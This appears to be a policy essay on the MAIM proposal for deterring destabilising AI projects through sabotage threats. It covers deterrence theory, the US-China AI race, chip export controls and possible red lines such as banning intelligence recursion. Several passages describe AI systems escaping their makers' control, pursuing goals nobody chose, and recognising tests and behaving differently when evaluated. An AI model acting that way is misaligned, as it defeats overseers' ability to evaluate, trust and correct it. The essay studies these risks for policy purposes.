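# Designing a strategy to deter destabilising AI projects without provoking escalation

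## The proposal and the ideas of deterrence behind it

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a way for states to deter one another from using artificial intelligence to seize dominance. They wrote in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that MAIM aims to "maintain strategic advantage, prevent escalation, and restrict the ambitions of rivals and malicious ...". Under MAIM, any state that bids for sole AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that this expectation will keep states from trying.

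Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Their article accompanied a much longer paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, which includes MAIM in a plan for national security. MAIM is partly a forecast and partly advice. The three expect states to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and they want governments to bring some order to those threats before a crisis. It helps to judge the forecast and the advice separately, because showing that sabotage is dangerous does not show that states will refrain from it.

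### Why a rival's AI project might look like a threat

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecast dates have quickly moved earlier since then, and many people now expect this within a decade.

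MAIM is mainly concerned with one route to superintelligence, which it calls an intelligence recursion. At present AI systems write code and run experiments, but people still direct the research. In a recursion, AI systems would do all of the research and development. Each generation would design a successor that did the same work faster or better, and the cycle would repeat without waiting for a human decision. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the prospect of fitting a decade of research into a year or a month. At anything like that pace, a lead of a few months could grow into one that no rival could close. Sceptics answer, as Rendall and colleagues report, that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything, which would slow the process.

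If the recursion works and the state behind it keeps control of the result, Hendrycks and Khoja expect that state to produce new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them. They mention missile defences, drones and cyberweapons, but they put more weight on the pace of invention than on any particular weapon. In the extreme case, the state could disarm its rivals' nuclear forces and attack without fear of retaliation. A promise to use the technology peacefully would not reassure rivals much. In their example, Russia would take no comfort from an American promise, because nothing would make the United States keep it once it had the advantage.

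Researchers disagree about how likely such an advantage is. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent opponent. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of MAIM, doubt that one state could pull decisively ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would turn a lead of months into a decisive one. No one has run a recursion, so the available evidence is not enough to resolve the disagreement. But there is reason to expect sabotage if governments believe a recursion would give a rival a decisive advantage, whether or not it would. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to attack.

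The state could also lose control of its AI. People would have given AI systems wide freedom to design their successors with little oversight, and those successors might pursue goals that nobody chose. Rendall and colleagues explain that training does not rule this out, because it rewards a system for what it does, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. Current systems also often recognise when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result. In the 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. The builder's intentions hardly matter in this scenario. Hendrycks and Khoja note that even an ally would have reason to worry, since the damage would cross borders.

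A "destabilising AI project" is one that could either give a single state overwhelming power or escape its makers' control. The two fears overlap but call for different reassurance. A state that fears domination wants some guarantee that its rival will not exploit a lead, while one that fears an accident wants evidence that the system is safe, which no treaty about peaceful intentions would provide.

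### The three parts of the strategy

*Superintelligence Strategy* has three parts, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarises as deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Deterrence, in the form of MAIM, deals with other states and is for governments that have large AI projects of their own or can disrupt someone else's. In the TIME article, the authors ask the United States to expand its cyberattack capabilities and watch rival AI programmes more closely, so that it can act on the threat.

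Nonproliferation deals with terrorists and other non-state actors who might use AI to engineer a biological weapon or attack computer networks. Threatening to wreck a data centre cannot deter a group that does not own one. The authors therefore want to keep dangerous capabilities away from such groups through controls on advanced chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) and through safeguards that developers build into their products. In TIME they compare AI chips to uranium.

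Competitiveness concerns the danger of falling behind. A country could deter every reckless project abroad and still grow weak if its armed forces and economy adopted AI too slowly or it lost its supply of chips. The authors call American reliance on Taiwan for AI chips a glaring vulnerability and want more chips made in the United States. The newsletter's account of competitiveness also covers the military use of AI, legal rules for AI agents, and policies to limit political upheaval from automation.

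The TIME sentence about MAIM's aims includes maintaining strategic advantage and restraining malicious actors. This seems too generous to MAIM, because the full strategy assigns those jobs largely to competitiveness and nonproliferation. Sabotage threats might contribute to both but cannot do either alone, so anyone who judges MAIM against that sentence is judging all three parts of the strategy together.

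### What a deterrent threat needs

Deterrence means discouraging an act through fear of the consequences. Coleman's encyclopedia entry, *Deterrence*, gives the example of a child who behaves to avoid a scolding. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence from compellence, which is a threat meant to make someone act. In his example, a driver who parks across the road deters another driver from advancing, and then only has to wait. To make the parked driver move, the other driver has to build up so much speed that only the parked driver can prevent a crash. Compellence requires the person making the threat to move first, set a deadline and say how much compliance is enough. "Go back" is a less clear order than "stop where you are" because it leaves open how far to go.

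Schelling also points out that a threat against something the opponent is already doing has some of the character of compellence, because the opponent has to change course. The United States and China both develop advanced AI today, so a demand that either of them stop would be compellence, with the difficulties that brings. A threat that applies only to a step neither has taken, such as a full intelligence recursion, stays closer to deterrence. This is one reason the choice of red line, the act that will trigger a response, so strongly affects whether the threat can work.

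In *Deterrence and Defense*, the political scientist Glenn Snyder (1961) brought together two subjects that strategists had tended to treat separately: discouraging an attack and coping with one that comes anyway. The distinction between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment comes from that book. Denial makes an act likely to fail, while punishment adds a penalty beyond the failure. Barnett (1993), writing for the Naval War College, uses the same division between expected failure and consequences too severe to accept. A steering lock deters a car thief by denial, and the prospect of prison deters him by punishment. The lock also protects the car if the thief still tries to steal it.

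MAIM works mainly by denial, the threat that the project will not succeed. Any wider punishment is an extra. The per Concordiam book review *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* reports a known weakness of denial, which is that a highly motivated challenger may go ahead even when failure is likely, so strategists often add a penalty. This weakness applies to MAIM because few prizes would motivate a government more than lasting superiority over every other state.

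Deterrence works only if the other side believes the threat. Coleman treats credibility as a combination of capability and will. Schelling observed that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, while in the 1960s some Frenchmen did doubt that they would defend France. A threat to fight for one's own territory is believable almost without being stated. Threats about events abroad are harder to believe, and an old way to make them credible is to remove one's own option of backing down. An army that burns the bridge behind it, for example, shows the enemy that it cannot retreat. But a government that commits itself in this way is stuck with the threat even if it has misread the situation.

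A deterrent threat also needs assurance, a believable promise that a state which holds back will not be attacked or exploited. Schelling's example is "One more step and I shoot", which gives the listener a reason to stop only if he believes that stopping will keep him safe. Schelling made the same point about war, where an enemy who expects to be attacked regardless has more reason to strike, and to strike sooner. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, counts this reassurance among the basic requirements of deterrence. She also warns that these requirements can conflict, so that steps which make a threat more believable may make the promise less so.

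An attack on a rival that has not yet struck can be pre-emptive or preventive. A pre-emptive attack responds to an assault that seems imminent. The usual example is Israel's air strike on Egypt in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in the Sinai, though historians dispute how close Egypt was to attacking. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from growing stronger when no assault is imminent. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s. It did not, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

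The literature on MAIM uses "preventive" and "preemptive" for the same thing. *Superintelligence Strategy* has "preventive sabotage", while the TIME article and the later reply to critics use "preemptive". On the ordinary definitions, disabling an unfinished AI project is preventive. Hendrycks and Khoja can call it pre-emption because they regard a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat to survival, and they suggest that pursuing such dominance could count as an act of war. A government that does not share this view would see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack on a research facility, and might respond to it as one.

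The last idea is crisis stability, which exists when neither side would gain by striking first, even when tension is high. Bombers parked on an open airfield weaken it because a first strike can destroy them on the ground, while missile submarines hidden at sea strengthen it because they could survive a surprise attack and retaliate. States can also damage crisis stability unintentionally. A system that one government buys for its own protection may look to another like preparation for a first strike, leading the second government to arm as well. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma, and Rendall and colleagues fear that the mere possibility of an intelligence explosion could set off a severe case of it.

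### From nuclear retaliation to sabotage

MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a full attack. If country A launched a surprise strike on country B, some of B's weapons would survive, however good the strike, and B would use them on A's cities. Nothing A could gain would justify that loss, so A holds back, and B holds back for the same reason. Neither needs to trust the other or be able to stop an incoming missile.

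A large nuclear arsenal deters little if an enemy can destroy it in one blow, so deterrence depends on the weapons that would survive an attack. Some Americans in the 1950s held that a few hundred hydrogen bombs were enough, however many the Soviet Union had. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued against such confidence in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), which the Air & Space Forces Association reprints. Deterrence also depends on leaving cities exposed, because a country that could shoot down its enemy's surviving missiles might be tempted to strike first. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which tightly limited missile defences.

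MAIM, like MAD, relies on mutual vulnerability, but it replaces retaliation with pre-emption. A nuclear power under MAD destroys its attacker after being hit, whereas a state under MAIM tries to disable a rival's project before it is finished, so that the dangerous system never comes into use. Hendrycks and Khoja draw this contrast themselves and use it to answer several objections. MAIM does not require weapons that survive a first strike. Nor does it require proof of who carried out an act of sabotage, because the risk of losing the project can deter even when the saboteur stays anonymous. It does require AI projects to remain open to disruption, so they advise states against protecting them so heavily that rivals see the protection itself as a drastic escalation.

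This is a fair reply to critics who test MAIM against every condition of nuclear deterrence, but it also weakens one argument for MAIM. In TIME, MAIM's proponents recommended it partly on MAD's record of preventing catastrophic war for decades, and MAD relies on the threat of retaliation. If MAIM works by a different mechanism, that record is at best weak evidence that it would do as well.

The change of mechanism means that a state must make the hardest decision earlier and with less certainty. An AI project gives no signal as clear as a nuclear explosion that the line has been crossed, and a state that waits for certainty may act too late. Lonergan distinguishes deterring the development of an AI capability from deterring its use, and she thinks deterring development is much harder. It is difficult to make a clear threat against a future system whose features nobody can describe, or to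 find reliable signs that a rival is near a tipping point. She allows that threats to what AI development depends on, such as energy supplies, data centres and access to chips, might still influence a rival's choices.

MAIM has one advantage over MAD, which is that the act it deters may be slow enough to interrupt. Schelling noted that deterrence has no second chance when the forbidden act is sudden and irreversible, but that resistance to a slower act may still persuade the other side to stop. A recursion that lasts months would leave time for warnings and limited disruption before anything worse, so the proposal calls for an escalation ladder, an ordered list of responses. A recursion that lasts days would leave little time for these earlier steps.

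The two systems also differ in how long they have to last. MAD has lasted for generations. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement in which they verify one another's conduct. That goal is more modest, though AI would be changing fastest during those years.

### The United States and China in late 2026

American companies still lead, but the size of their lead depends on the measure. In September Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, reported for the Associated Press that China was catching up quickly despite restrictions on advanced chips and the machines that make them. Samm Sacks, a specialist they interviewed, called the gap "narrow and fragile". The Chinese state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put the difference in performance in October at around 3 percent,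 the lowest on record. In late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models could slip as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger one's output. These figures need not conflict, since a few points on a test can represent months of work. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and a changing group of dozens in China. A saboteur would therefore have far more to watch in China. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", while Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. On the evidence of late 2026, the first project to come near superintelligence would more likely be American,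 and the threat of sabotage would come from Beijing or Moscow. The TIME article began with the opposite scenario, in which Beijing was on the verge of superintelligence and Washington threatened sabotage.

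## What the aims require and where they conflict

A strategy like MAIM is meant to keep a government's advantage, prevent escalation and restrain its rivals. Anyone who designs or judges such a strategy has to define beforehand what would count as failure. Otherwise, the government could claim to have achieved all three aims almost whatever happened. Defining failure also shows that some of the aims conflict.

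### A test for each aim

The TIME article doesn't specify whom the advantage would be over, how large it would be or how long it would last. The size is the hardest to specify. Estimates of the American lead in late 2026 range from a few percent on tests to most of a year, and a government can't judge from either kind of figure whether it is safe. It seems more useful to ask what a lead would let one state do to another. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr asks only that the United States avoid falling decisively behind. The Trump administration has announced a much larger goal, which Rendall and colleagues quote as "global AI dominance". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want an American edge, but they wrote that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities".

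A tolerable US lead in AI is large enough that no rival could use AI to coerce the United States, but small enough that no nuclear-armed rival has reason to think the United States could disarm it. An evaluator could judge the strategy by whether the lead it produces would meet both conditions.

A lead here mostly means a lead over China, since TIME gives Russia little chance of getting superintelligence first. A government can seek as large a lead over terrorists as it likes, because it doesn't need to reassure them.

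The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted roughly four years, and an article in Lawfare argues that AI capabilities will spread even faster than past weapons did, leaving little reward for a temporary lead. But a short lead might still be useful if it lasts long enough for a country to make its systems safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose case for racing is examined by Rendall and colleagues, wanted a lead that the United States could partly use up by slowing down at the critical moment to do this safety work.

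Escalation can range from secret sabotage to open strikes on data centres, a war over Taiwan or a nuclear exchange. A strategy could make some of these rarer and others more common, so an evaluator has to decide whether sabotage counts as a failure. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes war games in which the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both projects slowed down but carried on. That outcome is a success if the aim was to avoid war between nuclear powers, but a failure if the aim was to avoid attacks or to stop the projects.

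Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the race creates the danger of conflict whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, so the test should also compare the likelihood of war with and without it. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues think MAIM makes war more likely. They expect each side to watch the other with near paranoia, in what they call "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". An evaluator can't observe both outcomes, but can take one kind of conflict at a time and ask whether the strategy gives a government more or less reason to start it.

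For the last aim, an evaluator has to name both an actor and an act. MAIM would stop China from running an intelligence recursion but not from having good AI, so steady Chinese progress is not evidence of failure. For terrorists, the act is using AI to build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. The standard is much stricter for them, because a single successful release of an engineered disease could be a catastrophe, whereas delaying a rival state's project by even a year is worth something. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon writes that if AI let people anywhere design and release deadly, infectious pathogens, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try.

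The list of actors should also include domestic companies. Abecassis reads MAIM as a policy of limiting AI development at home while threatening sabotage to make rivals do the same. The TIME article mentions only the rivals.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

Whether MAIM can restrain a rival state depends on whether its threats deter. Abecassis drew on Mazarr's earlier work *Understanding Deterrence*, among others, for a checklist of seven conditions:

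1. The other side cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The state making the threat can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The other side believes that it is able to carry out the threat.
5. The other side believes that it is willing to.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the other side stands to gain.
7. The other side responds to costs and benefits.

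Abecassis illustrates the framework with American efforts to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The red line is implicit but easy to place, because China cannot invade without starting an attack and could hardly hide the preparations. The harder questions are whether the United States would be willing to retaliate and whether retaliation would hurt China more than taking Taiwan would benefit it. For AI, Abecassis doubts both that anyone could monitor the obvious red lines and that sabotage would do more than delay a project.

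Under MAIM the United States and China each make and receive threats, so every condition applies to both. American threats would have to deter Beijing, and Washington would have to hold back when Beijing threatened an American project. An American evaluator may find the second requirement easy to overlook.

The checklist does not include assurance, without which a rival gains nothing by complying. Abecassis does call for research on pairing threats with credible assurances, and adding assurance as an eighth condition would be sensible.

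### When a lead looks like a bid for dominance

Seeking an advantage can conflict with keeping the peace, because a lead that reassures one state can alarm its rival. This problem is known as the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and outsiders can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Building fortifications, for example, frightens neighbours less than building tanks.

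AI does badly on the second of these. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. A foreign observer cannot tell whether a data centre is serving customers, designing drugs or training a system for war, and finding out would require access to military and commercial secrets. Analysts disagree more about whether AI favours attackers. Mazarr says that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat AI as dangerously favourable to attackers. Fearon guesses that in conventional war it would favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better surveillance and targeting would find them.

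A national project to reach superintelligence first would make the dilemma much worse. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. The programme would race to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose such a plan because they think it assumes rivals would accept lasting inferiority, or the risk of an uncontrolled superintelligence, without trying to prevent either. They argue that rivals would more likely sabotage the project, so an effort to make the United States secure would give other states a reason to attack it. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they also suggest that in a race, US officials might tolerate a double-digit risk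 of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind.

Aschenbrenner saw a lead as the route to safety, because a healthy margin would let the United States slow down and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues argue that this plan requires China not to attack while the United States is pulling ahead, and then requires Washington to intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms or overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses. They also warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator inside the United States.

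Sarah Kreps makes a better argument for speed. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals have and may miscalculate. The shorter that period, the better, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, expects speed to make companies and governments cut corners on safety and security. Even if Kreps is right, her argument gives little support to a Manhattan Project, because it depends on transparency and the original was secret.

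It is unclear whether a state can forbid its rivals from pursuing what it pursues itself. The TIME article calls for the United States to make clear that "any rival destabilizing AI project" will bring retaliation. Yet American companies are open about their own plans. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, and they quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on how "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". To Beijing, an American threat against Chinese recursion would look like an attempt to eliminate competition.

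States sometimes use their greater power to enforce rules that they don't follow themselves. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons and bars its other members from having them, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But MAIM assumes that each side can disrupt the other. China would therefore have no reason to obey a rule that applied only to China, because obeying would mean losing the race.

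A shared rule would change this. Brundage separates a pre-emptive strike from a threat that enforces agreed safety standards, since the target of such a threat knows what it did wrong and how to stop. If the United States wants to forbid recursion abroad, it probably has to accept a similar limit at home and give up the fastest way to a decisive lead. This is MAIM's largest conflict with the aim of advantage.

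### Chip controls and a rival's help

Export controls on AI chips can keep computing power away from terrorists, and they can also hold back a major power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish these two purposes and build their nonproliferation policy around rogue actors. The TIME article presents stronger chip controls as a way to keep computing power from "dangerous people" and discusses the Western lead over China in chips separately, under competitiveness. The distinction is practical because a terrorist with an engineered virus is an enemy of both superpowers, so controls aimed at such people give Beijing little to object to, unlike controls aimed at China itself.

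American policy has never kept to this distinction. According to *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the United States had applied a blanket presumption of denial since 2022. Any chip above a performance threshold needed a licence to go to China, and the government was unlikely to grant one, whoever the customer was.

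In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office that runs export controls, relaxed its policy on chip exports to China. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that officials would consider applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. Euronews' *President Trump again eases restrictions on H200 chip exports to China* (2026) put the H200 at roughly six times the performance of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. It also cited a report that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for the year, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. According to NewsNation's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*, the change did not cover Nvidia's best chips, called Blackwell, or their successor, Rubin.

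The conditions in the new rule mix several aims. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists checks on customers and safeguards against remote access, which would help keep chips from rogue actors. It also lists proof of sufficient supply in the United States, which protects the American lead. The government's 25 percent share of the sales does not serve any of MAIM's aims. None of the listed conditions requires China to limit its AI projects in return. Brundage suggests such an exchange, in which access to the next generation of chips would depend on keeping to agreed safety standards.

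It is unclear whether China still wants the bargain. eNCA's *US allows Nvidia to send advanced AI chips to China with restrictions* relayed a report that Chinese officials would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, and had considered making companies buy a certain share of their chips from Chinese suppliers. If Beijing has learned to distrust American supply, it has reason to build its own, and each step towards doing so reduces what Washington can offer or withhold.

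Controls put at risk Chinese help that would be useful against terrorists who use AI. Mazarr proposes that the two governments coordinate against terrorists who might use it to make biological weapons. Fearon sees a common interest in limiting AI-enabled terrorism, though he expects the technology's peaceful uses to make this extremely difficult. Chinese companies release many of their models openly, so anyone can download the weights. Controls on American models and chips can't keep a dangerous capability from terrorists if a Chinese company releases a model that has it.

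Still, the conflict does not rule out cooperation. Washington and Moscow negotiated the non-proliferation treaty while aiming missiles at each other, because both wanted fewer nuclear states. China could likewise resent the chip controls and still cooperate against terrorists. But the controls make that cooperation politically harder, and Beijing could demand looser controls in exchange.

### Security that stops thieves but not rivals

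Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that AI projects have security good enough to defeat well-financed terrorists, but they do not ask companies to keep out the most capable states. The risk of theft is a strong reason to protect projects as heavily as possible, since a thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if China's spies can see roughly what American companies are doing, China has less cause to assume the worst and attack on a guess. Heavy protection would also weaken MAIM's deterrent, which depends on rivals being able to disrupt projects. A crash programme to close every weakness would take so much time and effort that it would hurt competitiveness. They add that if a state buries its data centres and refuses every demand for transparency, its rivals can conclude that it means to break out, and could then justifiably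 consider stronger measures.

Mazarr recommends nearly the opposite. He would hide and disperse parts of the American AI system, defend them actively and harden the rest, so that nobody could expect to cripple it in one attack. He thinks MAIM gets Cold War logic backwards, because leaving targets exposed preserves the temptation to strike first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also propose deterring conflict through resilience.

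Which side is right depends on what a government fears most. Hardening AI projects helps if the main danger is that a nervous rival will attack them, because the attack would fail, but if the main danger is that someone will complete a recursion, hardening would let them do it undisturbed. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps over a long period, so he worries less about a breakout. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months to years, and they want to be able to interrupt it.

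The paper's middle level of security also has problems. Many other thieves, including the intelligence services of smaller states, fall between a rich terrorist group and the best Chinese or American spies in capability, and a company can't easily build a defence that stops the terrorists but admits the spies. Stolen weights can also spread beyond the first thief, and foreign spies can probably copy whatever they can watch. Rendall and colleagues cite the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived, which would help stability but make it harder for anyone to keep a lead.

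States might resolve part of the conflict by treating inspection, theft and sabotage separately. A company could guard its model weights closely while its government let foreign inspectors check what the data centre was for, and the building would remain as exposed to physical attack as before. But cyber sabotage uses much the same access as theft, so strong protection for the weights would remove the more covert forms of disruption and leave mostly the violent ones.

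### Does a rival's lead threaten survival?

All three conflicts are severe because MAIM's proponents think a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks their reasoning into separate claims, and much of the rest depends on this one. If a lead in AI brought only wealth and prestige, no sane government would risk war with a nuclear power over it.

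The claim rests on what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call superweapons, inventions that could neutralise even a rival's nuclear forces. They compare the advantage of a state with sole control of superintelligence to the Conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs.

Fearon replies, in effect, that China and Russia have nuclear weapons and the Aztecs did not. The bomb was revolutionary because it let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and about 7 percent of America's, and its economy is tiny, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Despite an enormous advantage in wealth and weapons, the United States has not even been able to coerce it into giving up its nuclear programme. If that advantage achieves so little against North Korea, it is hard to see why an AI-driven boom would achieve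 much more against China or Russia.

To escape this, a state with superintelligence would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both unlikely. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, with no way to rehearse the whole operation. If a strike depended on 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 percent reliable, all of them would succeed only about 37 percent of the time. Backups would improve those odds, but the defender could worsen them by adding decoys. More intelligence doesn't obviously help, because the attacker also lacks information that it can't work out by reasoning, such as which route a general has picked by tossing a coin in private.

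Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Fearon mentions smuggled devices, weapons placed on the seabed and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia seems to have developed partly out of worry about American missile defence. If the oceans became transparent to sensors, countries could put their missile submarines in large lakes.

He concedes that all this fails if AI can do literally anything, such as control the minds of enemy leaders. But he says no policy could protect anyone in that case, and racing for such powers would make little sense because nobody could trust even their own government with them.

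Rendall and colleagues object that a threat is not improbable just because it is hard to conceive of. They suggest that people guessing how a superintelligence might beat a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. This is a reasonable warning against confidence, but it gives no positive reason to expect a disarming strike, and the obstacles Fearon identifies are specific. Fearon's argument is stronger on the narrow question of whether a lead would let one state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power.

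Fearon's argument does not, however, address the fear that a rival might lose control of its AI project, because he says he has no considered view on AI systems that themselves threaten security. A state could be entirely confident in its submarines and still want to stop a rival's reckless recursion. Fearon expects states to answer new threats to their deterrents with countermeasures, and he admits that this rearmament would bring its own dangers. If a recursion took only months, some countermeasures might arrive late, although the attacker would also have to build and field whatever its AI had invented.

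Karl Mueller stresses in the same collection that being right about the weapons doesn't help if leaders believe otherwise. Frelinger and Mueller consider belief in an overwhelming first-mover advantage dangerous in itself, because it drives the race. So Fearon could be right about the weapons while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right about how governments will behave.

This suggests an easy way to provide assurance, which is to make nuclear forces on both sides more certain to survive, so that a rival could tolerate a larger lead. The same reasoning weakens the case for sabotaging a project that threatens only the balance of power, but leaves a stronger case against one that its makers may not be able to control. Fearon would shift attention towards terrorism, which he considers the more worrying risk. If he is right, Chinese cooperation is more valuable, and the chip controls that endanger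 it are more harmful, than the superweapons argument implies.

### How the measures affect each aim

The table rates each measure against the four aims. Several entries depend on disputed forecasts, above all on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive.

| Measure | Keeping an advantage | Preventing escalation | Restraining rival states | Restraining malicious actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National race to superintelligence | Helps if it succeeds | Harms; invites sabotage | Harms; rivals may race too | Little effect |
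| Denying advanced chips to China | Helps while China depends on imports | Harms | Slows them | Mixed; fewer chips to leak, less cooperation |
| Denying chips to rogue actors only | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Helps |
| Security against terrorists but not major states | Harms; rivals can steal | Disputed: Hendrycks and Khoja expect calm, Mazarr temptation | Helps; projects stay open to disruption | Helps |
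| Security against every state | Helps | Disputed, for the same reasons | Harms if rivals do it too | Helps |
| One limit on recursion for all, including at home | Gives up the fastest route to a decisive lead | Helps if states can check it | Helps | Little effect |
| More survivable nuclear forces on both sides | Limits what a lead can achieve | Helps | Little effect | Little effect |

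## Choosing which AI projects to forbid

A limit on recursion that applied at home as well as abroad would ease the conflict between seeking an advantage and denying it to rivals. But governments need to know what such a limit covers, because intelligence services cannot watch for a "destabilising AI project" without a more concrete sign of one.

Abecassis's checklist tests a red line by whether a state can develop the dangerous capability without crossing it, and whether outsiders can tell when someone has crossed it. A red line for AI should also forbid little ordinary use and leave enough time to respond. No candidate passes all four tests. The things outsiders can see most easily, such as data centres, come early in a project and have many harmless uses. The dangerous step comes late and happens inside a computer, where it is harder to see.

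### Four candidate lines

MAIM's own candidate for a ban is the intelligence recursion, in which AI designs its own successors. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times. The ban would affect very little ordinary use, since a hospital or a bank can use excellent AI without asking it to design its successor. If recursion is the main route to superintelligence, the ban would also be hard to get around, although research directed by people might reach superintelligence more slowly. Its weakness is that outsiders can't easily tell what a data centre is doing.

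A second candidate is a list of dangerous capabilities. The appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* names three: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. The paper also reports that some systems without safeguards already beat experts on numerous virology tests, so a state that drew the virology line in 2025 would have found it already crossed. Virology also matters mainly because of terrorists, and threats between states do not deter them. Cyberattack is hard to forbid because militaries want the capability. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium triggered by hazardous capabilities partly because "militaries desire precisely these hazardous capabilities". A threat of sabotage would add the force that a voluntary moratorium lacks, but it would not reduce military demand for cyberweapons.

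Governments could instead cap the computing power that a developer uses to train one model. A cap is precise, and it would affect only the few largest projects. It also addresses one of Delaney's worries, that a state could enlarge its training runs so gradually that no single increase looked like the moment to intervene. But a developer can make a model more dangerous without exceeding the cap. Delaney expects large gains from better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. In the MIRI essay, Abecassis points out that models also improve considerably after their main training, through further training and software that lets them use tools and carry out long tasks.

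AI companies have discussed limits based partly on loss, which would avoid part of this problem. Loss measures how badly a language model predicts text during pretraining, the first stage of building it. Better algorithms lower the loss even if the amount of computing stays the same, so a limit on loss would capture improvements that a cap on computing misses. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but warns that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. An automated researcher needs those skills. A foreign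 government also could not use loss unless the company disclosed it.

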